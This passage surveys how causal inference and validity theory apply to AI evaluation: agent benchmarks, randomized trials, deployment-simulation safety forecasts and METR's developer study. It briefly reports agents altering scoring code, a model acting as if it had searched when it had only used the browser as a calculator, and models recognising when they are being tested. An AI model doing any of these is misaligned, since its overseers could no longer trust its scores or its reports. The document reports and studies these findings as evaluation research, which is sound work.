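The theorem requires the agent to do well under interventions on the variables that matter, and the agent is told what has changed. This may be why the theorem can hold even though Nastl and Hardt found that models using every available feature beat causal ones on 16 tabular tasks. A model that predicts income in a few American states doesn't have to handle so many interventions, so it can do well without learning what causes income. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decisions affect its reward but not the variables the reward depends on, so it doesn't cover a model that changes its own inputs.

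### Campbell's validity types in AI evaluation

Campbell had more direct influence on researchers who evaluate AI systems. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort the ways an evaluation can mislead into three categories, and they cite Campbell and Stanley's 1963 book for two of them. They use internal validity to mean that a benchmark score reflects an agent's ability, and external validity to mean that this ability carries over to real work. The third category covers dangerous actions that a good score can hide.

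What Kirgis and colleagues call internal validity is closer to Cook and Campbell's construct validity than to Campbell's internal validity, which was about whether a treatment caused a difference. Their list of threats still resembles Campbell's. Scores can be too high because agents look up the answers or alter the scoring code, and too low because of missing tools or a faulty scoring rule. Kirgis and colleagues note that the boundary between internal and external validity depends on the claim. An agent running out of its token budget threatens internal validity if the benchmark is supposed to measure general hacking ability, and external validity if it is supposed to measure one configuration with that budget.

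They recommend reading the logs of what agents did as well as the final scores. When they did this for a benchmark in which agents handle airline customers' requests, they found that the standard measure of whether an agent succeeds five times out of five had understated the best agents' performance by nearly 50%, because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts the framework of Shadish, Cook and Campbell more fully. It covers trials in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system. Its 33 guidelines rest on the four types of validity and a fifth principle, transparency. Some of the threats it adds come from the nature of the treatment:

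- people in the control group secretly use a chatbot
- the developer updates the model halfway through the study
- participants who have the AI help colleagues who don't

Campbell's followers would recognize the first and last of these as treatment diffusion. The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, and randomizing whole teams if colleagues are likely to share. They also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual one, and advise readers to treat a single trial as evidence about one configuration.

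Studying one fixed version of a model protects internal validity, but people may be using a newer model by the time researchers publish. Cronbach would probably have preferred a rougher study of the current model.

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) cite Manski on cases where the evidence supports only a range. They argue that an institution should then ask whether its action is justified throughout that range. One of their examples is a hiring model, because employers mainly see the performance of people they hired. Suppose a firm hired 300 of 1,000 applicants and 240 of those hired stayed for a year. Without assumptions about the other 700, the share of all applicants who would have stayed is anywhere from 24% to 94%. The model's accuracy among past employees doesn't show where in that range the true share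 lies.

### Transportability for benchmarks and explanations

Two papers from 2026 connect Pearl and Bareinboim's work to AI evaluation. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) studies arguments that join several results. For example, a model does well on a legal benchmark, a product uses the model, lawyers check the product's output, and a firm concludes that it can rely on the work. Even if there is good evidence for each step, the conclusion may not follow, because one study's outcome need not be the next study's starting point. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools kept them free of invented content, but a preregistered evaluation later found invented content in more than 17% of queries.

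Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the system, the population, the conditions and the outcome wherever two results are combined. In Bareinboim and Pearl's example, the results of a drug trial in city A and a blood-pressure experiment in city B can be combined. That would no longer be justified if city A measured blood pressure in a clinic and city B measured it over 24 hours at home, even though neither study would be any worse.

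According to Reynolds, selection diagrams give stronger results for a narrower class of claims, and an auditor should defer to them if the claim is causal. The audit covers claims that diagrams don't, such as whether a score measures reasoning, but it does not prove that an inference is valid.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply causal inference to interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They cite Bareinboim and Pearl on when a finding carries over, but rely mainly on Pearl's distinction between three kinds of evidence. For example, researchers may be able to predict a model's refusals of harmful requests from the activity of an internal component, which is an association. They may then alter that component and see refusals become more or less frequent, which is an effect of an intervention. This supports a claim only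 about the prompts they tested, and doesn't establish that the same alteration would work on new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

A selection diagram would separate two reasons why such a finding might fail. If only the mix of users' prompts has changed, researchers can reweight the effect by prompt type. If the developer has retrained the model, the diagram may need an S-node pointing to the refusal itself, and researchers may not be able to determine the new effect from the old experiments. Joshi and colleagues report that practitioners often see findings that held in the laboratory fail in use, but they don't say how often each reason is responsible.

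### Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour

OpenAI researchers ran one of the clearest recent tests of whether a result from one population of inputs holds in another. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They took conversations that users had held with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. With h for the conversation so far, the forecast is

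Σ_h P(misbehaviour | new model, h) × P_old(h)

This has the same form as Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for adjusting by age. But here nobody can record the target population in advance, because nobody has used the new model yet, so the researchers use the old model's traffic, P_old(h), instead.

A test of the method on releases in the GPT-5 series used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for a standard method that uses prompts that had previously provoked bad behaviour. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the new method was right 84% of the time when the change was that large.

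The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's in only 11 of 20 categories, and they were no better on average (p = 0.66). They beat it in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed a lot, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. The researchers froze these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method after the model's release. They also corrected some of the comparison figures later.

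The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming that the previous model's rate of 11.0 would stay the same would have been off by a factor of about three.

An error like this can arise because users brought different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two sources, the researchers ran the simulation again after the release, using conversations from GPT-5.4's own users. Comparing these replies with the earlier simulated ones isolates the effect of the change in conversations, and comparing them with the replies users received isolates the flaws in the simulation.

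| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | Source of the difference |
|---|---|
| Simulated on the old model's conversations, simulated on its own | Changed traffic |
| Simulated on its own conversations, real replies | Simulated environment |
| Simulated on the old model's conversations, real replies | Both |

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched reality perfectly, the biggest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed traffic can therefore explain at most a factor of 2.5 in the 21-fold miss, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the environment. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from what serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

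Reweighting the conversations could have corrected only the traffic error. A selection diagram would represent the larger error with an S-node pointing to the reply, because the same model could respond differently to the same conversation in the two environments. WhyShift found a similar split in tabular data, where most large losses came from changes in p(y|x). In this case, though, the larger error came from an engineering fault that the developer could repair.

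The same simulation also made tests harder to recognize. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from an evaluation, it labeled as evaluations at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test and 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. This reduces the problem that Campbell and Stanley raised, though it doesn't show that the model behaves the same when it does suspect a test.

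The forecasts and the checks both left out business customers, programming traffic, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data. Good agreement between them is therefore no evidence about the excluded users and conversations. Zadrozny made the same point about test sets selected in the same way as the training set.

Rare failures are a separate problem. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a single case. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a clean result provides. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful replies, the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than a quarter. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean results can't halve the odds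 that the true rate is a given value rather than half that value. These limits come from sample size, and Kaur treats the requirement that prompts resemble real use as a separate condition.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for it, an approach Horvitz and Thompson proposed for surveys in 1952. None of their 21 references is to the older work on selection, validity or transportability. They cite a 2013 paper on counterfactual reasoning by Léon Bottou and colleagues, which Amodei and colleagues had also cited. Jonas Peters, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later developed invariant causal prediction.

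### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into selection bias in a randomized trial. In early 2025 it had found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In August it began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

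METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR called these results an unreliable signal. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had chosen not to list some tasks. One avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Some were less likely to finish a task if METR had not allowed AI for it, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed.

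METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helps these developers. Its report doesn't mention any of the older methods, but each of them is relevant to the data.

Campbell would distinguish tasks lost before random assignment from tasks lost after it. A task that a developer never listed damages only external validity, because the comparison stays fair for the remaining tasks. Unfinished tasks damage internal validity. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the average time recorded without AI would be too low, and the trial would understate the benefit of AI. He would also worry about instrumentation, since developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

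Lee's trimming method would suit the unfinished tasks. If developers completed 95% of tasks with AI and 85% without, and AI never stopped anyone from finishing, the researcher could trim the AI group's completed tasks twice, once dropping the fastest 10.5% and once the slowest 10.5%. The two results would bound the effect on tasks that developers would finish either way.

To correct for the tasks that developers held back, Heckman's method needs a selection equation with a variable that affects whether a developer lists a task but not how long the task takes. Pay is a good candidate. The pay cut doesn't help, because it coincided with better AI tools and a new group of developers, but METR could randomize pay rates. METR would also need records of the tasks that developers didn't list, and the public lists of open issues that most such projects keep might provide some of them.

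Rubin's approach would be to ask developers to predict how much time AI would save on every task. If predicted savings were the only link between whether a task was listed and how much AI helped with it, METR could give more weight to the listed tasks with high predicted savings. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula would give the same adjustment. Neither approach would work if developers never listed the tasks on which AI helps most, because reweighting the listed tasks can't make up for the missing ones.

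Manski's approach would give a range for the average saving. Suppose developers held back 30% of their tasks, and AI saved 18% on the rest. If we assume only that AI saves at least as much on the held-back tasks as on the rest, and at most 90%, the average saving across all tasks is between 18% and about 40%. METR relies on the first of these assumptions when it calls its estimate a lower bound. The range doesn't include sampling error, which is large here.

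Researchers looking for invariant predictors could treat the returning developers and the new recruits as two environments and search for task features that predict the time saved equally well in both. But the intervals are so wide that almost any feature would pass this test.

Cronbach and Cartwright would first ask who the answer needs to apply to. METR wants to know how much AI speeds up AI research itself, so it most needs to study the developers who depend on AI most, but those developers did not take part. Some developers also said they now choose different kinds of tasks because they have AI, so the time saved on a fixed task may be the wrong quantity to measure, even if a trial measures it well.

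METR is considering several new designs. Higher pay and shorter trials should persuade more people to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. However, METR expects this design to put off more developers, and it would need more participants for the same precision. METR could also give everyone the same tasks. That would stop developers from choosing tasks, but the result would depend on whether METR's tasks resemble the ones developers would have chosen.
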